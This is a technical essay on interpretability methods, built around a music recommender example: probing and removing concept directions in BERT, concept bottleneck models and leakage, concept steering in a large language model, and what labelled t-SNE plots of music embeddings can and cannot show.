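2. Remove the probe's directions, refit and repeat until the probe is no better than always naming the most common label.
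3. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
4. Remove equally many random directions from the original vectors, to see how much damage any removal of that extent would do.
5. Attach the true part-of-speech labels to the altered vectors and retrain the last layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

The original accuracy was about 94%, because in this version of the test BERT had seen the word it was predicting.

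| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily find the start of a phrase, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

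The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random ones did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of the words with that label and the average of all other words. Accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations and 86.9% for the 12 parts of speech, while random removal left it at about 94% both times. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, caused smaller drops but led to the same conclusion.

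The random comparison is fairly lenient here. For grammatical relations, mean projection removes 41 directions, and 41 random ones out of 768 hold only about 5% of the variation in the vectors on average. The directions that separate the labels may hold much more, so researchers should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. The last step of the test is stronger evidence in this case. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the true labels back, accuracy rose above 96% for both newer methods and all three properties.

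These methods remove only what a linear probe can find. A recommender with several layers might reconstruct soul from what is left. Elazar and colleagues saw this happen in BERT. When they removed part of speech from one of its first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. An unchanged output after removal is therefore weaker evidence about a deep recommender than about a single-layer one.

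### Moving a song along the direction

Removal can show that a direction matters, but not whether it has the effect its name suggests. For that, researchers add to it:

$$h_\alpha=h+\alpha u.$$

If "soul" is a good name, a positive $\alpha$ should raise the song's score for listeners who play a lot of soul, and a negative $\alpha$ should lower it. A positive $\alpha$ should not also raise the score for metal fans. If it raises the score for techno fans instead, the recommender depends on the direction, but the name misdescribes its effect.

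Suppose the recommender is linear and multiplies the representation by a vector $r$ for each listener. The score then changes by

$$\alpha\,r\cdot u=\alpha\,\|r\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. Random directions also change the score a little. In a representation of 256 numbers, the cosine between $r$ and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06. A cosine of 0.3 for the soul direction would be nearly five times that, which chance would hardly ever produce. A cosine of 0.05 would be unremarkable, even though the score would shift every time in the expected direction. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test with many random directions and the same $\alpha$.

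If $\alpha$ is large enough to move the vector far beyond the range of real songs, the output mostly reflects how the recommender handles inputs unlike those in its training data.

### Side effects when factors are correlated

Soul and the 1970s are correlated, so an edit meant to change one score can also change the other. For example, in a representation of two numbers, the soul score might be the first number, and the 1970s score might be 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A song at (1, 0.5) would then score 1 on both.

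| Version of the song | Vector | Soul score | 1970s score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Soul direction removed | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Soul set to zero, 1970s held constant | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

If a recommender uses only the 1970s score, removing the soul direction still cuts its output from 1 to 0.4, which wrongly suggests that it relies on soul. The edit in the last row leaves its output at 1, correctly showing that it does not. Both edits would reduce the output to zero for a recommender that did use soul.

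The better edit has the drawback of moving the song further, to a point that represents a 1970s record with no soul in it. If the collection has plenty of 1970s folk, the recommender has been trained on similar vectors, but if it has none, the result may again reflect an unfamiliar input.

Mean projection can mix two factors even if the network stores them at right angles. Suppose each song is represented by two numbers, where the first is 1 for soul and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for the 1970s and 0 otherwise. If 80% of soul songs but only 20% of other songs come from that decade, the two groups' averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), and the method removes the direction of their difference, (1, 0.6). This moves a 1970s folk song from (0, 1) to about (−0.44, 0.74), so it loses about a quarter of its 1970s score even though its soul score was already 0. Comparing averages within each decade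 gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

Giving the true labels back doesn't fully solve this problem. If removal damaged the 1970s score, a retrained recommender could use the soul labels to guess the decade and recover some of its accuracy. The recovery would look like evidence that the recommender had relied on soul.

### What a changed recommendation proves

An edit that passes these checks shows that this recommender's output depends on the edited part of the representation, for the songs tested and for changes of about that size. Confirming the factor's name requires separate evidence.

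The edit also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the music. Koh and colleagues give a medical example. If swelling tends to accompany severe arthritis, correcting a model's estimate of a patient's swelling can improve its estimate of the arthritis, but reducing the actual swelling might do nothing for the disease. Similarly, raising the soul score shows how the recommender would treat a different vector. Finding out whether its listeners would enjoy a more soulful recording requires an experiment with listeners.

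### Forcing the decision through named outputs

Instead of testing for reliance afterwards, engineers can build it in. In a concept bottleneck model, one network $g$ predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second network $f$ gets only that list:

$$\hat y=f(g(x)).$$

A music service could build a recommender this way by giving it only the 50 predicted tag weights. Overwriting the soul weight would then change the recommendations if $f$ uses that weight.

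Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The x-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs, while the bird task used 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two networks in three ways. Independent training fits $f$ on the true concept labels. Sequential training first fits $g$ and then fits $f$ on $g$'s predictions. Joint training fits both at once, with a weight $\lambda$ on predicting the concepts correctly.

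| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The multi-task network, the closest to the music design, did best on birds, but users can't improve its answer by correcting its concepts. In the bottleneck models, replacing just two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the error in x-ray grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, presumably because its $f$ had learned from true values.

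In one joint model, $\lambda$ was 0.01, so training put little weight on the concepts. Correcting the predicted concept values made the model's grades slightly worse. The final network had evidently learned to use the ten numbers as something other than measures of the concepts they were named after.

### How a soft score carries unnamed information

Bottleneck models usually pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and such a score has room for more than one fact. Suppose the soul output takes these values:

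| | Soul | Other music |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the output identifies soul perfectly, but the final network can also use it to separate fast songs exactly from the rest. Because of this concept leakage, a recommender that picks only fast songs could work from this one number, and its explanation would list "soul" as the only input.

Joint training encourages concept scores to carry extra information about the final prediction, because errors in that prediction also adjust the scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured the effect by training x-ray models with only one concept each. Models given the radiologists' true value for the concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had lower errors, 0.44 to 0.50, even though they had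 to estimate the concept from the x-ray, so they must have passed information about the grade through a number that was supposed to describe, say, bone spurs. Models with independent training did about as well as those given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Their data contained no fours or fives, so the true answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to decide from the first network's two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. A digit's score for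 "4" depends on how much it resembles a 4, and this varies enough between the other digits to help separate odd from even.

In another experiment, three independent numbers were each positive or negative, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had labelled outputs for only two of them. The two true labels determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third number. They differ in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the pairs of one "yes" and one "no" case are tied, and the best possible AUC from the labels is $1-\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=0.875$. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two outputs also carried information about the third number. Each output could predict that number with an AUC of about 0.75.

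### Closing the leak or adding a side channel

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the tempo information in the soul example. Rounding is less effective with many concepts, because a long list of yes-or-no answers can identify an input quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about digit images. Making the concept outputs uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

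Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires each output to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding more. They add a penalty for any information beyond the concept.

Another approach leaves the named concepts incomplete and adds a side channel, an unnamed path from the input to the final prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes one such proposal, which attributes leakage to the bottleneck's small size and adds unlabelled concepts to reduce the leakage. In the three-number experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled output for the missing number. The output did not reliably represent that number, and sometimes held information about the two labelled numbers instead.

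An unnamed side channel also makes edits harder to interpret. If it encodes a named factor such as soul too, setting the soul weight to zero removes only one copy of that information. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using adversarial training to remove information about the named factors from the side channel.

Several measures of leakage are available. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. By this measure, the digit model leaks 19 percentage points. The measure doesn't suit models with side channels, which can exceed that limit legitimately. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for each concept,

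$$\mathrm{CTL}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. Suppose the task is to pick fast songs, half of all songs are fast, and tempo is unrelated to soul. The true soul label then reveals nothing about the answer and the score reveals everything, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

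A low leakage score can also mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a probabilistic version 0.108, and a model called ECBM 0.002. ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so training puts little pressure on it to encode extra information in them. Its low score comes from bypassing the concepts, which a bottleneck is meant to prevent. Editing the concepts would quickly reveal this.

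### Correct edits that make the prediction worse

Some leakage may be worth keeping, since named concepts rarely cover everything a task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the final predictor to the bottleneck can substantially reduce its accuracy. It proposes that leakage is harmless if the side channel holds all the useful information that the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in that concept's output.

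Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions are not enough. Even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount. For example, suppose a recommender adds together a soul score and a side-channel number. For modern disco, the soul head wrongly outputs 1, but the side channel has learned to output −1, giving the correct total of 0. If a user corrects the soul score to 0, the side channel still outputs −1, so the total becomes −1 instead of 0.

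To see how common such harm is, Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers with a side channel and different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. One existing remedy trains the model to do well when all concepts are correct. With this remedy, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a penalty for every step that increases the loss lowered this share to 51.4% and hardly changed accuracy. The remaining harm was mostly tiny, as the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

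The problem was worse when the concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species. It can also occur with a complete set of concepts, because correcting "soul" but not "funk" may create a combination absent from the final network's training data. Most users would correct only two or three concepts out of 50, which is the least tested situation.

### Language models with named concepts

Bottlenecks are also used in text generation. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built models whose named units let users detect a concept and steer the output. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the idea to protein sequences. The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a library of over 33,000 concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens in *Scaling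 Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size, most of which had much more training, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

Just before the output, Steerling splits its internal vector into named concepts $\hat k$, unnamed concepts $\hat u$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$. Because the last layer is linear, the score of each possible next word $y$ splits in the same way:

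$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

A named concept's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues report that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but the model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. A word whose score came 10% from named concepts, 80% from unnamed ones and 10% from the remainder would count as 90% explained.

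Calculating a concept's contribution exactly doesn't guarantee that its name is accurate either. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its calculated contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the name would be incomplete. To limit such leakage, they often replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones during training. They phased this out by the end because true labels aren't available when people use the model. None of their four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage.

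They also tested steering by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors while it generated text. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and on quality.

| Condition | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

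Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was worse. After the main training, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the model never having been steered during training. They therefore included steering in the further training. In a smaller comparison, this raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so most of the stronger response to steering seems to have come from the rest of the further training. The comparison did not include steering with random directions of the same length, which would have shown how much of the loss in quality comes from disturbing the model at all.

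When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to turn that concept down, words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because they happened to point the opposite way. The researchers fixed this by lowering the scores only of words that the concept promotes. A music service that let listeners turn down "soul" would need a similar check on which songs move up as a result.

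## What a t-SNE plot with topic terms can and cannot show

Kim and colleagues ran no such interventions. They support their case for semantic explainability with a single figure, the labelled plot of GTZAN clips as represented by a network trained on five learning sources. They placed the clips in a plane with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method designed to put points with similar representations close together. They enlarged several areas and printed the strongest predicted topic terms over them, using several types of learning source.

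Kim and colleagues reported no measurements with the figure. They did not calculate how often neighbouring clips share a term, compare the figure with one from an untrained network, or say how they chose the areas to enlarge. They wrote only that the figure "suggests this indeed may be possible".

The choice of network also makes the plot a favourable case. The network was among the best 5% on GTZAN's own genre task, so its representation is likely to keep genres apart when the same collection is plotted. An average network would give a better idea of what to expect.

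### The clips in the plot

GTZAN has 100 half-minute clips for each of its ten genres. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, found 100 published studies that had used it. Apart from his own work, only five showed any sign that somebody had listened to the clips. He listened to all of them and found many faults:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Exact repetitions | 50 |
| Further excerpts from a recording already included | 21 |
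| Other versions of a song already included | 13 |
| Clips whose listener tags fit their genre label badly | 93 |

Repeated clips and artists make a plot look better organised than it is. The jazz clips include 13 pairs of identical Coleman Hawkins excerpts. Each pair gets identical representations, so its two clips appear in nearly the same place and share topic terms whatever the network has learned. All 100 blues clips come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae clips are by Bob Marley. Seventeen of the blues clips are by Robert Johnson, who recorded in the 1930s, so a tight group of them might reflect the crackle of old records as much as the musical style.

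Wrong labels cause the opposite problem by making correct predictions look like mistakes. GTZAN labels the Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" as disco. A hip-hop term printed beside it would be right, but would look wrong if the points were coloured by genre label. Sturm estimated that a perfect classifier would agree with GTZAN's labels only about 94.5% of the time. In *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen re-examined two studies that had reported that neural networks learn better music features than hand-designed ones, because both studies had relied on GTZAN.

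For their genre task, Kim and colleagues used a version of GTZAN without the known repetitions. One such version, described on Hugging Face, has 930 clips, split into parts of 443, 197 and 290. But the plot's caption refers to each sample in GTZAN, so the plot probably still includes the repetitions.

If some of the clips come from songs the network trained on, the heads may have memorised those songs' factors, which would make the clips' terms look more accurate than terms for new music. Kim and colleagues say the extent of this overlap is unknown because GTZAN has no confirmed list of tracks. However, Sturm had already identified 919 of the 1,000 clips, first with a fingerprinting service and then by hand. Comparing his list with the training songs would show the overlap for most of the clips.

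### How t-SNE arranges the points

The method first turns distances into probabilities. Let $x_i$ be the representation of clip $i$. The affinity of clip $i$ for clip $j$ is

$$P_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

Nearby clips get most of the probability, and $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly it falls with distance. Users set $\sigma_i$ indirectly by choosing a perplexity $\rho$, roughly the number of neighbours each clip should have. The program then finds the $\sigma_i$ for which the entropy of clip $i$'s affinities is $\log_2\rho$. For example, if a clip has only two others around it, at distances 1 and 2, then $\sigma_i=1$ gives them affinities of 0.82 and 0.18. The entropy is 0.69 bits and the perplexity is $2^{0.69}$, or about 1.6 neighbours.

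Each clip gets its own $\sigma_i$, which is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose one can look similar in size on the plot.

The program then averages the two directions, so that all the values for $n$ clips sum to one:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{P_{j\mid i}+P_{i\mid j}}{2n}.$$

The positions on the plot, $y_i$, have affinities of their own:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\left(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

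This function falls more slowly with distance than the first one, which leaves more room for clips that are only moderately similar. The program looks for positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities,

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i\ne j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}},$$

by moving the points step by step against the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j\left(P_{ij}-Q_{ij}\right)\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}.$$

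If two clips are closer in the representation than on the plot, $P_{ij}$ exceeds $Q_{ij}$ and t-SNE moves them together. In the reverse case, it moves them apart. The process ends at a local minimum, so a different starting layout can produce a different plot.

The t-SNE loss penalises placing close neighbours far apart much more than placing distant points close together. A pair with $P_{ij}=0.010$ and $Q_{ij}=0.001$ adds 0.023 to the loss. With the values swapped, the pair contributes −0.002 and is penalised only indirectly, because the affinity it takes up on the plot is no longer available to other pairs. As a result, the loss strongly favours keeping close neighbours together but only weakly constrains the distances between separate groups.

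### A constant that disappears

Add the same number $C$ to every squared distance between different clips. Each term in the first formula then becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2+C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The factor with $C$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. In the example with two neighbours, squared distances of 1,001 and 1,004 give the same affinities, 0.82 and 0.18, as 1 and 4 did. The entropy of the affinities is also unchanged, so the program chooses the same $\sigma_i$. Any given arrangement of points therefore has the same loss as before, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots.

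The data, however, may have changed a great deal. A common measure of how strongly a point belongs to its cluster is the silhouette score,

$$S=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for compact, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation. Take two clusters in which all distances are 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters, and add 1,000 to the squares:

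| | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 1,000 to the squares | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

In the second dataset, a clip is almost as far from its own cluster as from the other one, but the t-SNE plot can still show two clearly separated groups, as it does for the first dataset.

Something like this could easily happen with recordings. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance has the same effect as giving each clip its own extra dimension, where that clip has the value $\sqrt{500}$ and all others have 0. Those dimensions could stand for features peculiar to each recording, such as the singer's voice, the melody or the microphone. If these features account for nearly all the distance between songs and genre for very little, t-SNE can discard them and still display the differences in genre.

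*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) identifies this property as a cause of exaggerated clusters, but also cites evidence that it helps filter out noise in high-dimensional data. A researcher looking for faint groups may find it useful. But it is a serious problem for the claim that genre organises the space, because the plot hides how faint the groups are.

### What the theorems establish

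Bergam and colleagues generalized the example. For any dataset with clusters and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose average silhouette is $\epsilon$ times as large and whose possible t-SNE plots are the same at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero.

They also built such an impostor for a real collection of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were much weaker, but its plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell's nearest neighbour stays the same. A group of soul clips on the music plot may therefore be good evidence that soul clips have other soul clips as neighbours, but it is almost no evidence of how much closer those neighbours are than the rest.

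Researchers often run principal component analysis (PCA) before t-SNE, keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. The constant then no longer cancels exactly. But in tests with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues could still produce similar plots from data with very different cluster strengths.

A second theorem shows that very similar datasets can produce very different t-SNE plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, perhaps one with two groups and one with ten, there are two datasets that can produce them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by any smaller margin. The researchers demonstrated this with 200 points that were all almost equally far apart. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so it is worth checking how much they vary in a music representation before trusting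 any plot of it.

A single added point can also ruin a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated properly, and then added one point at the overall average. The two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. If points have 2,000 independent coordinates with variance 1, two of them are about $\sqrt{4000}=63$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{2000}=45$ from the average. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and reduces the affinity t-SNE assigns between the original points. In music data, a very average-sounding track that is close to all the others might have the same effect.

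The effect also appears on real text. Adding 220 such central points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the t-SNE plot's silhouette score, which was computed only on the original articles, grouped by their true topics.

t-SNE does the opposite to outliers, pulling them towards the other points. It makes each point's affinities for the others sum to one before averaging, however remote the point is, so even an outlier has neighbours that it should be near. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the rest of the data, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). They prove that, for large datasets, no finished t-SNE plot can show a value much above 3.27, and in practice they rarely saw more than 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 credit card users that included 50 fraudsters, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters with everyone else, whereas PCA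 kept most of them apart.

This makes the overlay worse for unfamiliar recordings. The lawnmower recording, which the heads cannot reject, could appear at the edge of a group of metal clips with a list of metal terms beside it.

### What a visible cluster is still worth

Despite the theorems, t-SNE plots can be informative. Bergam and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that t-SNE will show clusters in the data if they are compact, roughly spherical and far enough apart. If soul and metal formed two such clusters in the representation, the plot would show them.

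The proofs guarantee that t-SNE will show the clusters in data that meets their conditions, but readers need to infer from a plot which clusters the data has. Some real collections with clear clusters do not meet those conditions, and t-SNE fails to show their clusters even with sensible settings. The lack of a visible soul group would therefore be weak evidence that the representation has none.

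Biologists have argued at length about how useful such plots are. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, then use t-SNE or the related method UMAP to look for cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the distortions make the plots counter-productive for exploration. For example, four songs that are all equally far from one another in three dimensions cannot all be equally far apart in a plane. Chari and Pachter recommend starting from a specific hypothesis and choosing a method to test it.

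In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) respond that this verdict depended on unsuitable measures of quality. They accept that the plots do not preserve high-dimensional distances. But when they measured whether neighbours and known classes stay together, they found that the plots can still provide biologically relevant information.

The two sides therefore agree about distances and disagree mainly about what the plots are for. Both can be right. In the example with the added constant, neighbours stay in exactly the same order, so a measure based on neighbours would detect no change, while one based on relative distances would detect an enormous one. Lause and colleagues' argument is more relevant to someone browsing a music collection for similar songs, and Chari and Pachter's is more relevant to the claim that named factors account for the arrangement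 of the whole space.

Accurate neighbourhoods are not guaranteed either. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any method that reduces data to a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all possible inputs. The size of the problem in a particular collection has to be measured. Biologists already have tools for this. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes one that flags suspicious points and helps to choose settings, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes one that displays the distortion on the plot itself.

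### Why neighbouring clips share topic terms

Topic terms provide little independent confirmation of a t-SNE plot, because the output heads compute them from the same representation that t-SNE arranges. Clips in the same area get similar terms even though t-SNE doesn't use the terms as input, but the shared representation would produce most of this agreement.

The score of factor $k$ for a clip with representation $h$ is $a_k=w_k\cdot h+b_k$. For a second clip with representation $h'$, the lead of factor $k$ over factor $j$ changes by

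$$(a_k-a_j)-(a'_k-a'_j)=(w_k-w_j)\cdot(h-h'),$$

and the size of this change is at most

$$\|w_k-w_j\|\,\|h-h'\|.$$

If the soul factor scores at least 2 higher than every other factor for the first clip, and no two weight vectors are more than 4 apart, then soul is also the strongest factor for every clip within 0.5 of the first. The softmax function preserves the order of the scores, so all these clips get the same printed terms.

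This argument also holds for an untrained head with random weights, even if the 50 lists of topic terms are attached to its outputs in any order. Each list is the strongest wherever its score is higher than those of the other 49, and each of those comparisons has a flat boundary. The head therefore divides the space into at most 50 connected regions, each with its own label.

How similar the terms are depends on the angle between two representations. Let the weights of a random head be independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and leave out the constants $b_k$. Across such heads, the correlation between two clips' scores for a factor is

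$$\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}=\cos\theta.$$

Two clips with a cosine of 0.95 thus get random scores with a correlation of 0.95. With two factors and normally distributed weights, the chance that both clips have the same strongest factor is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the clips' vectors. That chance is 90% here and 50% for clips at right angles. With 50 factors it is lower, because more factors score close to the highest, but it is still far above one in fifty.

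The argument still holds when each head reads only its own block, as in the published plot, because the squared distance between two clips is the sum over the blocks:

$$\|h-h'\|^2=\sum_t\|h_t-h'_t\|^2.$$

Clips that are close in the full representation must be at least as close in every block, so each of the five heads tends to give them similar terms. Even two random heads would produce a consistent pair of labels across a pane, so a pane where the tag head gives "funk" and the year head gives the 1970s throughout does not show that two sources have confirmed each other. Only the labels' fit with each other and with the music depends on training.

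One source can also dominate the sum, and therefore the layout, while another barely affects it. If the average squared distance is 4 in the tag block and 24 in each of the other four, the tag block supplies only 4% of the total. The plot would be covered in tag terms that had almost no influence on where the points went. Plotting each block separately, or rescaling the blocks to the same average distance, would reveal this.

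Topic terms on a plot can still be informative if they fit the clips, since a random head would be as likely to put "black metal" on a region of string quartets as on a region of metal. Whether the terms fit depends on the accuracy of each factor, which researchers can measure with held-out labels and without a plot. They cannot count the smoothness of the overlay as further evidence.

### Can distances between songs be trusted?

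Even a plot that showed the representation perfectly would be of limited use if distances in the representation had little to do with how music sounds. In a later paper, *Are Nearby Neighbors Relatives?* (2019), Kim and colleagues tested whether changes to a recording that listeners would not notice can alter which songs a network treats as similar. All the networks were substantially more vulnerable to realistic disturbances than a traditional way of encoding audio. A clip's position on a plot might therefore depend partly on how the file was compressed.

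Distances can also reflect musical properties that listeners care little about. McCallum, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Data-Augmentation on Local Embedding Properties*, studied a network trained to give excerpts from the same track similar representations. Such excerpts usually share a tempo and a key, so tempo and key strongly affected which tracks became neighbours. When the researchers sped a track up or slowed it down, its representation moved away from the original's but came closer again at half and double speed.

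McCallum and colleagues then trained the network to ignore tempo by using pairs in which one excerpt was artificially faster or slower. Tag precision among each track's eight nearest neighbours rose from 36.3% to 39.9%, while a probe for tempo became less accurate, as expected. They also point out that even when a probe can recover a property, neighbouring tracks may not share it.

The network in the published plot learned from labels, so tempo may affect its neighbourhoods less. But a music network trained on tempo, or on recognising excerpts from the same track, could have the same problem.

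Comparisons with human judgements are more encouraging. Grafinger, Widmer and Schlüter (2026), in *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings*, used 879 sets of three excerpts for which listeners had largely agreed on which of two excerpts was more similar to the third. Distances computed from a network trained to predict tags agreed with the listeners' judgements in 80.5% of cases, and distances computed from Jukebox, a model that generates music, in 81.5%. Two older measures designed by hand reached 72.8% and 74.5%, and guessing would get 50%. On a second set of human judgements, Jukebox and one of the older measures both reached 96.8%.

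These results need some care because they cover only the 879 of 4,000 sets on which listeners agreed. The tag network also did worst of all the methods on a collection of ballroom dances, where rhythm matters most. Grafinger and colleagues suspect that the network's three-second excerpts are too short to capture rhythm. The music study used even shorter excerpts, at 2.5 seconds, but its tempo source did very well on a similar collection, so length may not be the whole explanation.

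Other sets of human ratings could test a network's distances more specifically. *Assessing the alignment of audio representations with timbre similarity ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) used 2,614 ratings of how similar pairs of instrument sounds are. For whole recordings, *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) sorted pairs of clips into four bins by the similarity of their representations, to test whether listeners agree.

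### Making and testing a labelled plot

For a more convincing version of the published plot, researchers would first remove repeated clips, record the artist of each remaining one, and use Sturm's list to exclude songs from the training set. They would also choose the network without looking at its results on GTZAN.

They would then run t-SNE with, say, ten random starts at each of the perplexities 10, 30 and 100. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* warns that the number of visible clusters can vary strongly with perplexity. Some programs start from a PCA layout by default, so changing the random seed hardly tests anything in them. A group that appears in only a few of the 30 plots should not get a label. Even a group that appears in all of them could be very faint in the original space, because the same constant cancels in every run.

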